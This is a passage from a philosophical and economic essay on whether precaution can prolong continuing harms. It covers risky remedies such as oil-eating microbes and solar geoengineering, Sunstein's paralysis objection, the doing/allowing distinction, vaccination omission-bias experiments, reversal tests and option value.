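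The objection about continuing harm applies when the remedy is itself new and risky. Stone's example is the use of microbes to clean up oil spills and nuclear waste. The spill or waste keeps doing damage if the microbes aren't released, but releasing them may let them spread beyond the site and do damage of another kind. Stone points out that a rule giving the environment the benefit of the doubt is little help here, because the environment is at risk either way.

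Irreversibility does not settle whether to release the microbes, because either choice could do permanent harm. A manufacturer can recall a car with a sticking accelerator, but, as Stone says of genetically modified organisms, nobody can recall something that persists and spreads in the wild. Nobody can bring back the seabirds that the oil kills either. Stone doubts that irreversibility should count as a separate factor at all, since people irreversibly use things up every day when the benefit is worth it. He thinks the worry about organisms that nobody can recall is mostly about how much damage they might do and how much it would cost to contain them, and both questions also apply to the oil.

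The two kinds of case can also overlap, because stopping one harmful activity may prolong or increase another. Sunstein notes that many substitutes for asbestos are also carcinogenic, and that a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Because of such risk trade-offs, a regulator who bans something has to ask what people will do instead. A ban on asbestos simply stops a harmful activity if a safe substitute is available, but it is also a risky remedy if the only substitute is dangerous.

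### The argument premise by premise

For risky remedies, the case against the precautionary principle goes as follows.

1. Doing nothing lets a serious harm continue.
2. The principle restricts a remedy that might itself do serious harm.
3. The principle does not examine doing nothing as strictly as it examines the remedy.
4. So the principle can protect the greater of two harms.

The first premise is true of any serious continuing harm, but it is easy to overstate the harm of doing nothing, which is only the harm that the remedy would have prevented. If a disease kills 1,000 people a year and a drug has a 30% chance of saving half of them, withholding the drug leads to an expected 150 more deaths a year. The harm of doing nothing can also shrink over time. Waves, sunlight and native bacteria gradually break up spilled oil, so the harm from leaving a spill alone may fall each month.

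The second premise is true of the strong form. Under the prohibition version, for example, nobody may release the microbes until they show that there is no appreciable risk. The weak form restricts nothing and may even help the remedy, since a cleanup agent is arguably one of the measures that, under the Rio Declaration, governments should not postpone because of uncertainty. The argument therefore does not apply to precaution in general.

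Whether the third premise is true depends on how the precautionary principle is worded. The premise is false of the European Commission's procedure and, at least on paper, of the Wingspread statement, since both require decision-makers to examine inaction too. MacLeod's *Unifying the Precautionary Principle* (2004) collects nine formulations. Under one of them, by the environmental lawyer James Cameron, regulatory inaction is unjustified when its environmental risks are uncertain but not negligible.

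But "regulatory inaction" means failing to regulate, so Cameron's wording gives a much stronger argument against a government that lets a factory go on polluting than against one that blocks a cleanup. If a company needs a permit to release microbes that would clean up oil, a regulator who bans the release has acted, even though the oil stays where it is.

Rules that reverse the burden of proof have a deeper problem with continuing harms that nobody is now causing. MacLeod describes such rules as covering the decision to continue a harmful activity as well as the decision to start one, so in principle an established industry can bear the burden too. But a disease or an oil slick has no proponent, so the only party who has to prove anything is the one offering the remedy. For harms of this kind, the third premise is therefore true of any rule that relies mainly on the burden of proof.

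Habits of thought add to the imbalance. Sunstein argues that people tend to believe nature is benign, worry more about unfamiliar dangers than familiar ones, and overlook the side effects of regulation. He says heat waves get much less public attention than air travel. An official with these habits may examine a new remedy far more closely than an old harm, even when a rule requires examining both.

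The premises establish only that precaution *can* protect the greater harm. If the drug that would save an expected 150 lives a year also had a 1% chance of causing a single disaster that killed 10,000 people, the expected loss from the disaster would be 100 lives, and a ban would do more harm than good within the first year. If the chance of disaster were 5%, the expected loss would be 500 lives, and a ban would do more harm than good only if the disease would otherwise continue for more than about three years and four months. Giving extra weight to catastrophes would make the break-even point later. Showing that precaution is protecting the greater harm therefore requires estimates of the harm's rate, its likely duration and the remedy's risk, and people often disagree about those estimates.

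### When every option is forbidden

Sunstein's best-known objection is that the obvious remedy, examining inaction as strictly as action, makes the strong form of the precautionary principle useless. He takes the strong form to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The risk needs some scientific plausibility, but not much. Since every option carries such a risk, the principle rules out every option. Sunstein (2008) writes in *Precautions & nature* that the principle "condemns the very steps that it requires".

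One of Sunstein's examples of a continuing harm is arsenic in drinking water. In 2001 the American government was considering lowering the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. According to Sunstein, the stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives. The strong form of the precautionary principle seems to require the stricter limit. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug wells with even worse water.

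Sunstein also says that spending so much money may cause deaths. One study he cites estimates one death for every $7.25 million spent, and another estimates one for every $15 million. On those estimates, spending $200 million would cause between 13 and 28 deaths. He does not endorse either figure, and other economists dispute the effect. These doubts hardly matter under the strong form of the principle, which requires only a plausible possibility of harm. The principle therefore forbids both the old limit, because of the arsenic, and the new one, because of its side effects.

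Another of his examples is ground-level ozone. Low levels may damage health and even kill people, but there is evidence that ozone protects against skin cancer and cataracts. A regulator required to guard against any plausible harm would have to both reduce the ozone and leave it alone.

Sunstein's argument and the argument by premises are the two sides of a dilemma for the strong form of the principle. If the principle does not apply to inaction, it can block the remedy for a continuing harm. If it applies to inaction as strictly as to action, it forbids both the harm and the remedy. Critics often raise both objections at once, but a single version of the principle cannot have both faults in the same case.

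The dilemma arises only when risks are not compared. In the arsenic case, the worst estimates are 112 deaths a year under the old limit and 28 under the new one, plus an unknown number from bad wells. Those figures are rough, but a regulator can use them to compare the two limits. Under the strong form, the regulator still cannot choose, because any risk above a low threshold is a reason for prohibition, whatever its size.

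### The paradox of precaution

Harris and Holm (2002), in *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox*, raise a similar objection about medical research. They were answering Walter Glannon, who warned in *Extending the human life span* (2002) that genetic manipulation of ageing might harm people in the distant future. Over many generations it could alter natural selection, so that harmful mutations that now take effect late in life would take effect earlier. More people might then fall ill and die young. He thought this was a reason to pause before using the technology widely, and Harris and Holm read his argument as an appeal to the precautionary principle.

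Harris and Holm's "paradox of precaution" concerns sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that Glannon had used as an illustration. One copy of the sickle cell gene protects people against malaria, while two copies cause the disease. Removing the gene from the population would prevent the disease but also remove the protection. Harris and Holm reply that if people pause for this reason, thousands will die of sickle cell disease in the meantime, so the caution itself causes a harm that ought to make people cautious.

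The case is a paradox only if the principle applies to the pause. In Harris and Holm's wording, the principle applies when "an activity" threatens serious or irreversible harm, and it is doubtful whether a moratorium is an activity. If it is, the principle requires people both to pause and not to pause, as Sunstein says of the strong form. If it isn't, the principle requires them to pause and takes no account of the patients, which is an unattractive result but not a paradox.

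Harris and Holm's paradox is a problem only for the strong form of the precautionary principle. They describe their version as fairly weak and infer that any stronger version must fail if theirs does. But their version requires measures that "effectively prevent the possibility of harm", such as a moratorium or a prohibition, even when the harm is unlikely. Neither the Rio Declaration nor the Wingspread statement requires that.

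The sickle cell example also makes the choice look starker than it is. The feared loss of malaria protection comes from removing the gene from future generations. A treatment that altered only a patient's blood cells would address the continuing harm without changing what anyone inherits, so it would not create the distant risk. Anyone who claims that precaution prolongs a harm should first check whether a safer remedy exists.

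Sandin (2006), in *A Paradox Out of Context*, objected that Harris and Holm had taken the principle out of its context, and noted that precaution is a familiar idea in medicine. Holm (2006), in *Reply to Sandin*, answered that considering the context does not dispel the paradox. Context can help, because a doctor deciding whether to operate already considers what will happen to the patient without the operation. Medical caution therefore normally covers the risks of both operating and not operating. But this supports Sandin only if a precautionary rule about new technologies also covers the risks of going without them. If the rule covers only the risks of the technology, Holm is right that the problem remains.

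Two of Harris and Holm's other arguments bear on continuing harm. The first is that strict precaution blocks the research that could show a remedy to be safe. A rule against any possible harm forbids growing a genetically modified crop commercially, but also the large field trial that would test it, the small trial before that, and even laboratory work. They call this an infinite regress of precaution. It would be especially bad for a continuing harm, which would go on while the remedy stayed permanently untested. But the regress stops if the principle applies only above some level of harm, since a laboratory experiment usually puts much less at risk than a commercial release.

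The second is about timing, since the harm Glannon fears lies many generations ahead. Harris and Holm argue that giving it great weight requires very pessimistic assumptions about what people will be able to do about it by then. This is a good reason to treat a distant harm as less certain than a present one, but it doesn't justify ignoring the distant harm, because an inherited change might be very hard to undo.

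### How defenders answer

Supporters of precaution can limit the principle to serious threats backed by credible evidence. Some limit is necessary. Harris and Holm joke that if a grave danger to one person were enough to trigger the principle, it would have ruled out apple pie, because people have choked on it. A higher threshold also removes most of Sunstein's conflicts, because a small or speculative side effect would no longer count against a measure that prevents a serious harm.

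Requiring credible evidence tends to help people who are already suffering. A continuing harm has usually left a record of illness or damage, so it easily meets the requirement, while many fears about the remedy do not. The precautionary principle then supports acting, rather than leading to the paralysis Sunstein describes, unless there is good evidence that the remedy is also dangerous.

Limiting a precautionary rule to serious threats can bring back the bias against treating continuing harms, unless the rule measures those harms by their total over time. Suppose a rule applies only to events that could kill at least 100,000 people. It would apply to a remedy with a tiny chance of killing 100,000 people at once, but not to a disease that kills 2,000 people a year, although the disease kills 100,000 people in 50 years.

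Another answer is that the risks on the two sides are seldom equal. Supporters of strong climate policy can say that warming is far more dangerous than the cost of cutting emissions. Sunstein accepts this reasoning but says it turns the principle into a different one, a method of weighing risks with special attention to unlikely catastrophes. He is right that this is a considerable change, because anyone who relies on it has to estimate the size of both risks and can no longer use uncertainty as a reason not to. But the method still differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis if, as Buchak suggests, people give the worst outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would justify.

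Comparing the risks sometimes counts against the precautionary measure. Sunstein cites European limits on aflatoxin, a cancer-causing substance that moulds produce in stored food. Analysts expected the limits to prevent one death a year in the European Union, where 33,000 people a year died of liver cancer. World Bank economists estimated that the limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts to the Union by 64%. A comparison of totals would not show that the cost fell on African farmers, who were much poorer than the European consumers the limits protected.

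Steel's consistency test offers another way out of paralysis. In the microbe case, a regulator could set a standard of evidence that is met for the damage from the oil but not for the risk that the microbes would escape and do serious damage. Only the oil would then count as a threat, and the principle would recommend the cleanup. This works when the evidence is clearly better on one side. If there is equally good evidence of serious damage on both sides, no standard of evidence can separate them, and the regulator has to compare the harms or choose a narrower target.

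### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the Earth. The most widely discussed method is to spray sulphate particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put enough sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere to cool the planet by roughly half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Nobody has deliberately tried to do this on a global scale.

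Climate change belongs to both kinds of case. Burning fossil fuels is an existing activity that does harm, and precaution supports cutting emissions. But some of the damage is a delayed effect of gases already in the air, which would keep the planet warm for centuries even if emissions stopped tomorrow. Ending the activity would not end the harm quickly, so a risky remedy may look attractive.

On one precautionary reading, governments should prepare to use spraying against warming. Warming threatens serious and irreversible damage, and uncertainty about the details is no reason to postpone a measure that could limit that damage. Spraying might work within a year or so, much faster than emissions cuts can lower temperatures, so a government that ruled it out would be accepting whatever damage the extra warming did in the meantime. Stone mentions geoengineering among the projects that governments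 might manage directly as a precaution when the uncertainties are large.

On the other reading, precaution forbids solar geoengineering. The particles could damage the ozone layer and change rainfall that hundreds of millions of people depend on, and they would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic. In 2010 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, citing the precautionary approach, called for no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it, with an exception for small-scale research. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols argued in *Precaution and Solar Radiation Management* (2012) that a measure that itself threatens catastrophe cannot be an appropriate precaution against another.

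Her rule is a sensible default when safer measures would be enough. It is harder to defend when they would not be, because it rejects a remedy with a small chance of causing catastrophe even if doing nothing is much more likely to lead to one. Which risk is larger here is unknown and may vary by region.

Geoengineering would also replace one accumulating risk with another. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so somebody would have to keep replacing them. If greenhouse gases stayed high and a war or political collapse stopped the spraying, most of the postponed warming could arrive within a decade or two. With a 0.5% chance of interruption each year, the risk over a century would be about 39%. Starting is a step risk that also creates a state risk, because the dependence on spraying lasts until people have removed enough carbon dioxide to stop safely.

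Limiting the principle to serious threats doesn't help, because warming and spraying both pose them. Steel's consistency test seems to favour spraying, since there is much better evidence of damage from warming. But the evidence about spraying is weaker partly because nobody has tried it. A regulator who set the standard of evidence high enough to disregard spraying's dangers would be counting ignorance about the remedy in its favour, which would be an odd way to apply a precautionary principle.

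Small experiments could reduce some of this ignorance, for instance about how the particles behave and affect ozone, but they could not show what years of spraying would do to the monsoon. The authorities at Hansson's lake could treat one bay first, but winds in the stratosphere spread particles around the globe. Scientists would also need a release so large and lengthy to distinguish its effect on rainfall from ordinary variation in the weather that they would already be doing much of what they meant to test.

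## Whether allowing harm is as bad as causing it

The argument that precaution can leave the greater of two harms in place depends on the assumption that a death from an untreated disease is as bad as a death from the treatment. If killing people is worse than letting them die, a regulator might be right to hold back a remedy that would save more people than it killed. People who accept this distinction between doing and allowing harm think that both need a justification, but that causing harm needs a stronger one.

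The distinction between causing and allowing harm differs from the one between moving and keeping still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the example of an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up. It also describes a donor who phones her lawyer to cancel a payment to a starving child; she acts, but arguably only lets the child die.

### Foot's cases and Rachels's bathtubs

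The philosopher Philippa Foot compared two people who could each save five lives by killing one person. A judge can frame and execute an innocent man to prevent a riot in which five others will die. A trolley driver can steer away from five people and onto a track where the trolley will kill one. Foot thought the judge must not kill but the driver may. She argued that the judge would be killing one person instead of letting five die, whereas the driver will kill somebody either way.

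Foot also distinguished four ways of contributing to a harm. She counted starting or sustaining a harm as doing harm, and removing a barrier to a harm or failing to prevent it as allowing harm. A company that opens a polluting factory starts the harm, and a company that keeps the factory running sustains it. An official who cancels the inspection that would have closed the factory removes a barrier, and a passer-by who could have closed it fails to prevent the harm.

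Judith Jarvis Thomson replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch. The bystander has to choose between killing one person and letting five die, yet most people think he may turn the trolley (Thomson later decided that he may not). This is a problem for Foot's explanation, but the distinction between killing and letting die can still matter. Frances Kamm imagines five people on each track. A bystander who diverted the trolley from one group to the other would clearly do wrong, so killing does seem to need a justification that letting die does not.

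James Rachels challenged the distinction between causing and allowing harm in 1975 by comparing two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and does not save him. Jones seems no better than Smith, although he only let the boy die. Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, and that when a killing does seem worse, something else must explain the difference.

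Shelly Kagan objected that a factor can matter in some circumstances but not others, so a single pair of cases cannot show that it never matters. Warren Quinn distinguished how bad a wrong is from how much justification it would have needed. The police need less justification than a stranger does to enter a home without permission, but when they have none, their break-in is at least as bad as a stranger's. Similarly, killing may need a much stronger justification than letting someone die, even if the two are equally bad when unjustified. Smith and Jones have no justification, so the bathtub cases cannot show what a regulator with a good reason may do.

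### Why causing harm might be worse

Jonathan Bennett thought the difference between causing harm and allowing it was mostly about how many ways a person had of avoiding the harm. If someone pours salt on a slug, nearly anything else she could have done would have spared it, whereas if she leaves a slug in the path of a car, nearly anything she could have done would have led to its death. This hardly seems a moral difference, and Bennett thought people care about it because avoiding a killing is usually easier than saving a life. When the two are equally easy, he thought, it makes no moral difference. An official can approve a remedy as easily as refuse it, so on this view the distinction would not excuse a refusal.

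But Bennett's account gives odd results in unusual cases. In one of Quinn's examples, settling dust will close an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill, unless Henry moves. Almost any movement would save Bill, so on Bennett's account Henry counts as doing the harm if he keeps still. Most people would say he lets Bill die.

Quinn defended the distinction by appealing to people's authority over their own bodies. If others may kill someone whenever they stand to gain more than he stands to lose, his body seems to belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this does not explain why rights against harm should take priority over rights to help. She suggested that Quinn's argument gives no more reason to prioritize rights against harm than to prioritize rights concerning the upper half of the body.

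Fiona Woollard tried to supply the missing reason in 2013 and 2015. She starts from imposition, where one person's needs or behaviour intrude on what belongs to another. Doing harm imposes on the victim, and a duty to prevent harm imposes on the helper, who has to use her own body or belongings for somebody else's sake. Woollard argues that people's bodies and belongings are really theirs only if they have protection against both kinds of imposition, which means a rule against doing harm and permission to allow some harm. The book review *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* objects that her account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm.

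Only part of this defence carries over to regulators. Deciding on a drug doesn't require an official to give up her body or her property, so she has little claim to the permission to allow harm that a helper has. The patients whom the drug might kill still have a claim against being harmed. Woollard also holds that removing a barrier can count as doing harm if the barrier belonged to the victim. On that view, a government does harm if it confiscates medicine that patients have bought, but allows harm if it declines to pay for the medicine. A ban on sales lies in between, because the medicine still belongs to the company.

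Giving extra weight to harm by action could give people a reason to do as little as possible. Almost any act eventually leads to harms and benefits that nobody can foresee. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) cites an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that doing good has no special moral significance to match that of doing harm. If they are right, the unforeseeable harms would outweigh equal benefits instead of cancelling out. Supporters of the distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore have to explain why remote, unforeseeable harms do not get the extra weight.

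### Whether governments can plead omission

One could compare a health ministry facing an epidemic to Foot's driver, who will kill people whatever he does, or to Thomson's bystander, who could walk away. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2006) in effect put every government in the driver's position. They argue that governments always have to choose among policies for regulating other people, so officials cannot excuse the results of a policy by calling it an omission.

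Sunstein and Vermeule's main example is the death penalty. They assume for the sake of argument that a disputed American study was right to find that each execution prevents about 18 murders. They then compare two policies. One consists of prison sentences and programmes to stop prisoners reoffending, and the other adds execution to these measures. They argue that a government that keeps the first policy is choosing the one under which more innocent people die, even if it is only leaving an old law in place. Similarly, they argue that a court that refuses to stop a factory from fouling a neighbour's air has given the factory a right to pollute.

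An opponent could reply that a government without the death penalty does not intend murders, and that murderers cause them. Sunstein and Vermeule answer that if regulators rejected a car safety rule, nobody would accept the excuse that they did not intend the crashes. They add that most philosophers who believe in absolute-sounding rules against killing allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake, and that saving 18 people for each one killed could plausibly be enough.

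Sunstein and Vermeule are right that officials have to defend an old policy as much as a new one, but this does not show that allowing a death is as bad as causing one. Jones also had to choose what to do as he stood by the bathtub, so if having to choose erased the distinction for officials, it would erase it for private people too. Foot's judge is a public official, as responsible for keeping order as any legislator, yet most people think he must not execute an innocent man to save five. *Killing in Good Conscience* objects that Sunstein and Vermeule's logic would justify other injustices by the state as well as executions.

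Stephen John took nearly the opposite view in 2007. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that governments have an institutional duty not to harm the population, and that this duty overrides their weaker duty to do good. On this view, a regulatory decision that leads to harm is worse than one that leads to an equal loss of benefits. Such a strict duty makes sense for institutions that can use force and that people cannot easily leave.

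But governments also have duties to protect people that a bystander lacks, since people pay taxes and obey the law partly in return for being kept safe. John's ranking is convincing when the benefit is something like cheaper food, but less so when people are dying of a disease that the ministry exists to control, because ending a continuing harm is more than doing people a favour. The ministry probably lies between the driver and the bystander. It has less excuse for allowing deaths than a private person has, but it still has more reason to avoid causing deaths than to avoid allowing them.

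### Who bears the risk and who agreed to it

Sven Ove Hansson objected in 2005 to adding up harms and benefits without regard to who receives them, or to whether people accept a risk willingly or have it imposed on them. Suppose a drug and a chemical spray would each save 100 lives and cause 20 deaths. The patients know the danger and choose to take the drug. The spray would save people in one valley and kill people in the next, who get no benefit from it and were never asked. The spray is much harder to justify, even though the totals are the same.

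Consent therefore removes most of the moral objection to many risky remedies. If adult patients understand an experimental treatment and want it, a regulator cannot object that the risk is being imposed on them, though she may still doubt that they understand the treatment. Remedies that affect everyone in an area are different, because residents cannot each choose whether to accept the risk. The risks of superintelligence raise the same problem on a far larger scale.

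Requiring everyone's agreement would give each person a veto. A fair procedure could instead let the affected communities decide together and compensate those who bear the risk without sharing the benefit. How much a lack of consent matters also depends on what is causing the continuing harm. If a factory is causing the harm, its owners are already imposing a risk without consent, which is a reason to act against them. If the harm is a disease, nobody is imposing it, and the lack of consent counts mainly against the remedy.

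### What the vaccination experiments found

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from action worse than equal or greater harm from inaction. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 undergraduates to imagine a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely but has side effects that kill some children, who may not be the ones the disease would have killed. The students gave the highest death rate from side effects that they thought a government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Anyone who wanted only to minimise deaths would accept a rate of 9 in 10,000. Only 9% of the students gave an answer that high, while 57% answered between 1 and 8, and 23% would tolerate no deaths. When the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, 47% accepted a rate of 9.

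In a second experiment, students tolerated about 5.5 vaccine deaths per 10,000 children on average when deciding for their own imagined child and 5.8 when deciding on a law. Ritov and Baron then told them that only 100 in every 10,000 children were susceptible to the side effects and that no available test could identify them. The overall risk was the same, but the averages fell to about 4.4 and 4.6. Similar information about who was susceptible to the disease made no significant difference. A third experiment with 30 students had the same result. Hearing of a hidden group at risk from the vaccine made 18 less willing to vaccinate and 3 more willing, while hearing of a group at risk from the disease made 8 less willing and 10 more willing.

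These students treated uncertainty unevenly, as critics say some precautionary rules do. Doubt about the remedy counted against it, but doubt about the disease had no consistent effect. Officials deciding whether to suspend a vaccine, as several European governments did in 2021, may be prone to the same mistake.

A fourth experiment produced much larger numbers. When the vaccine killed 10 children in 100,000, the disease had to kill, on average, 2,584 in 100,000 before the 40 students would vaccinate, more than 250 times as many. When the vaccine killed 1,000, the average was 10,693, about 11 times as many. A few extreme answers can greatly raise an average, so these ratios may not describe a typical student.

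Ritov and Baron write that most of their subjects showed no bias, which is hard to reconcile with their first experiment, in which 80% of the students gave answers below 9. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether studies like these show an omission bias at all. The students' decisions were also imaginary, and people responsible for others may behave differently. Ritov and Baron mention an earlier study with Hodes in which people in a position of responsibility leaned towards action.

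Later work supports the finding that people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, though the effect is probably modest. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated a 1991 experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron. Their 313 participants rated harm by action as more immoral, and the person who did it as more responsible, by at least 0.45 of a standard deviation. FORRT's database entry, *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, lists this as a successful replication. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45, with a wide confidence interval of 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for moral judgement and blame than for decisions, and there were some signs that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones.

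### Why the bias does not refute the distinction

Experiments can show that people judge harm by action more harshly, but not that they are wrong to do so, unless we already assume that only the number of deaths matters. A student who thinks killing is worse than letting die would also have given answers below 9, and would also have been more willing to accept the vaccine when it killed only children who were going to die anyway.

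Ritov and Baron do argue for the assumption. Suppose someone must either kill 5 people or let 10 die, all drawn at random from the same population. Everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if the person does nothing, so everyone would prefer the person to act. This is a good argument when everyone faces both risks. It is even better for a parent, because the same child faces both risks and nobody is sacrificed for someone else. But it fails for the spray that kills people in the next valley, because those people are safer without it.

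The students accepted about the same risk for their own child as under a law covering all children. If they had been trying to protect people from being sacrificed for others, we might expect them to accept more risk for their own child. The effect of the hidden risk group is even harder to defend, because the group's existence did not make the vaccine more dangerous. People seem to apply the distinction between causing and allowing harm in cases where it serves no purpose, which is a reason to be suspicious of strong feelings against a remedy. The distinction may still serve a purpose in other cases.

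### The reversal tests

People may also favour inaction because it preserves the way things are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and some with cheaper, less reliable service. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second preferred what they had, and fewer than 6% of either group wanted what the other had.

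Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. To see how it works, suppose malaria kills 1,000 people a year in a district, and scientists could cut the deaths to 500 by releasing modified mosquitoes that reduce the number of malaria-carrying insects. Opponents think having fewer mosquitoes would be worse overall, perhaps because bats and fish eat them.

1. Consider a change in the opposite direction, such as breeding more mosquitoes.
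2. If the opponents think this would be bad too, they are committed to the view that the present number is about the best possible.
3. Of all the possible numbers, very few can be the best, so the opponents need to explain why the present one is.
4. If they cannot, they have reason to suspect that they are biased towards the status quo.

The double reversal test adds a temporary outside change. In Bostrom and Ord's example, a poison in the water lowers everyone's intelligence and a permanent gene therapy offsets the loss. The malaria version has three steps.

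1. Suppose unusually wet weather is about to cause 500 more malaria deaths a year, and the release would keep the total at 1,000. Would the release be a good idea?
2. Years later the weather returns to normal while the modified mosquitoes are still working, so deaths are about to fall to 500. Should anyone breed more mosquitoes to keep them at 1,000?
3. If the answers are yes and no, there is a strong case for the release now, in normal weather, because it would lead to the same result.

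One answer open to opponents is that the change itself would do harm. Americans argue this way when they refuse to adopt the metric system without claiming that feet and inches are better. But the harm of changing would occur only once, while the malaria deaths continue. If it were as bad as 200 deaths, the release would prevent enough deaths to offset it in about five months.

They can also argue that the present arrangement has settled into a good balance. Bostrom and Ord accept this for the size of the human heart relative to the body, because evolution would have removed a much worse ratio. But they also argue that conditions change, that evolution may never find the best arrangement, and that it does not aim at human wellbeing. The last point is especially strong for a disease, so ecological balance is a better reason to worry about bats and fish than to keep malaria.

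The argument from risk is more serious. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, and that unexpected results can be good. But they assume that their example, a way of raising intelligence, is medically safe. For many continuing harms, the dispute is mainly about whether the remedy is safe. The malaria test shows that fewer mosquitoes would probably be better, but not that releasing modified insects is a safe way to reduce their numbers.

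The tests also do not deal with consent. Bostrom and Ord ask only whether the consequences would be good and leave open whether moral rules might forbid producing them. A vote by the villagers against the release matters even if they are biased. Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test applies in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord claim, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof.

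### How much extra weight inaction needs

Suppose the release has a 10% chance of killing 10,000 people, perhaps because a more dangerous insect replaces the malaria mosquito. The expected number of deaths caused is 1,000. The release also prevents 500 malaria deaths a year until a safer remedy arrives. Inaction is better only if causing a death is worse than allowing one by a factor greater than the total number of deaths prevented divided by 1,000.

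| Years until a safer remedy | Malaria deaths prevented | Deaths allowed that one death caused must outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | More than 1 |
| 4 | 2,000 | More than 2 |
| 10 | 5,000 | More than 5 |
| 36 | 18,000 | More than 18 |

On average, the students who tolerated 5.5 vaccine deaths to prevent 10 deaths from disease treated causing one death as about as bad as allowing 1.8. With that weighting, they should favour the release if malaria would otherwise last more than about three years and eight months. Students who tolerated no vaccine deaths would have to reject the release however long malaria would otherwise last.

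Most people think Foot's judge must not kill one man to save five, which seems to support a weight above 5. But the judge would be deliberately killing a particular innocent person, whereas nobody releasing the mosquitoes would intend any deaths. Many people who condemn the judge accept vaccination programmes that they know will kill a few people. For unintended deaths from a public health measure, a weight of 2 is easier to defend than a weight of 5, though no argument so far establishes an exact number.

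The weight also depends on what the government is doing. If it would carry out the release itself, it would cause any deaths from the insects but only allow those from malaria, so the extra weight applies to the deaths from the insects. If the villagers have agreed to the release and paid for it, and the government sends police to stop it, the government is arguably causing the malaria deaths too. The extra weight then applies to both sides and cancels out. In that case, stopping the release causes more deaths than it prevents if malaria would otherwise last more than two years.

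## Waiting for evidence while harm continues

The mosquito example treated the chance of disaster as fixed. If scientists could lower it by studying the insects for a few years, waiting might save lives overall, depending on how much they are likely to learn and how many people malaria would kill in the meantime.

### Keeping a choice open

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that it can justify delay even for someone who cares only about expected value. Their example was wild land that nobody can restore after development. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

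Suppose a government could dam a wild valley. The dam would bring £20 million in its first ten years and £80 million afterwards. The undammed valley is worth either £140 million, perhaps because a plant there yields a drug, or nothing. Both are equally likely, and people will find out which is true in ten years. Building now brings £100 million, which is more than the expected £70 million from never building. Waiting ten years and building only if the valley proves worthless brings more than either, an expected £110 million (half of £140 million plus half of £80 million).

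The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Here, a government that waited and learned nothing would build the dam late and get £80 million. Learning adds £30 million to that, which is the quasi-option value. But waiting also gives up the dam's first £20 million, so it is only £10 million better than building now. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning if the land is preserved (here £30 million) from the net value of preserving it (here £10 million). A government needs the net value to decide whether to wait.

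Delay has this value only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and waiting brings new information. If nobody will learn anything about the valley, waiting loses £20 million and gains nothing. If the government could remove the dam at no cost, it should build now and remove the dam if the valley proves valuable, which would bring an expected £130 million.

Option value therefore favours whichever choice is easier to undo, which may be to act. The OECD notes that a policy's costs, like the damage it prevents, can be irreversible, since much equipment has only one use. When a harm is continuing, deaths during the wait for evidence are irreversible too.

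### Whether better science to come justifies caution now

Larry Epstein generalised the early results in 1980 by showing when the prospect of better information gives people more reason to stay flexible. But his condition gives no clear answer for pollution that builds up over time. Gollier, Jullien and Treich took up that problem in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000). In their model, people consume a good in two periods, and its toxic effects accumulate, as with fossil fuels or asbestos. They compare two societies with the same present beliefs about the danger, only one of which will learn more from scientists before the second period, and ask whether that society should consume less now.

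The prospect of learning more about a danger has two opposite effects on people's reasons to cut consumption now. Better information will help them adjust their later consumption to the true danger, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to cut back now. But their later consumption will also vary more, because it will depend on what scientists find, and this gives them a reason to cut back now.

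How people value consumption determines which effect is stronger. If *v* is the utility of consumption, economists measure absolute risk aversion by −*v*″/*v*′. They measure absolute prudence, the strength of the motive to save against an uncertain future, by −*v*‴/*v*″. Gollier and colleagues found that better information justifies consuming less now only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion.

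In the most common type of utility function, a single number γ, called relative risk aversion, describes people's attitude to risk. At a level of consumption *c*, risk aversion is γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition holds only if γ is at most 1. Someone with a γ of 1 would be indifferent between her present consumption and an even chance of doubling or halving it. Many people would refuse that gamble, and for a society of such people the result is reversed. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and say that a value of about 30 would be needed to explain why shares have paid so much more than safe investments.

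In the numerical example, with γ at 0.5, better information cut the best level of first-period consumption from 10 to 4. When people also could not remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed, the best level fell below 2. With γ at 2, better information raised the best level if people could remove the stock faster than it decayed, and had no consistent effect if they couldn't.

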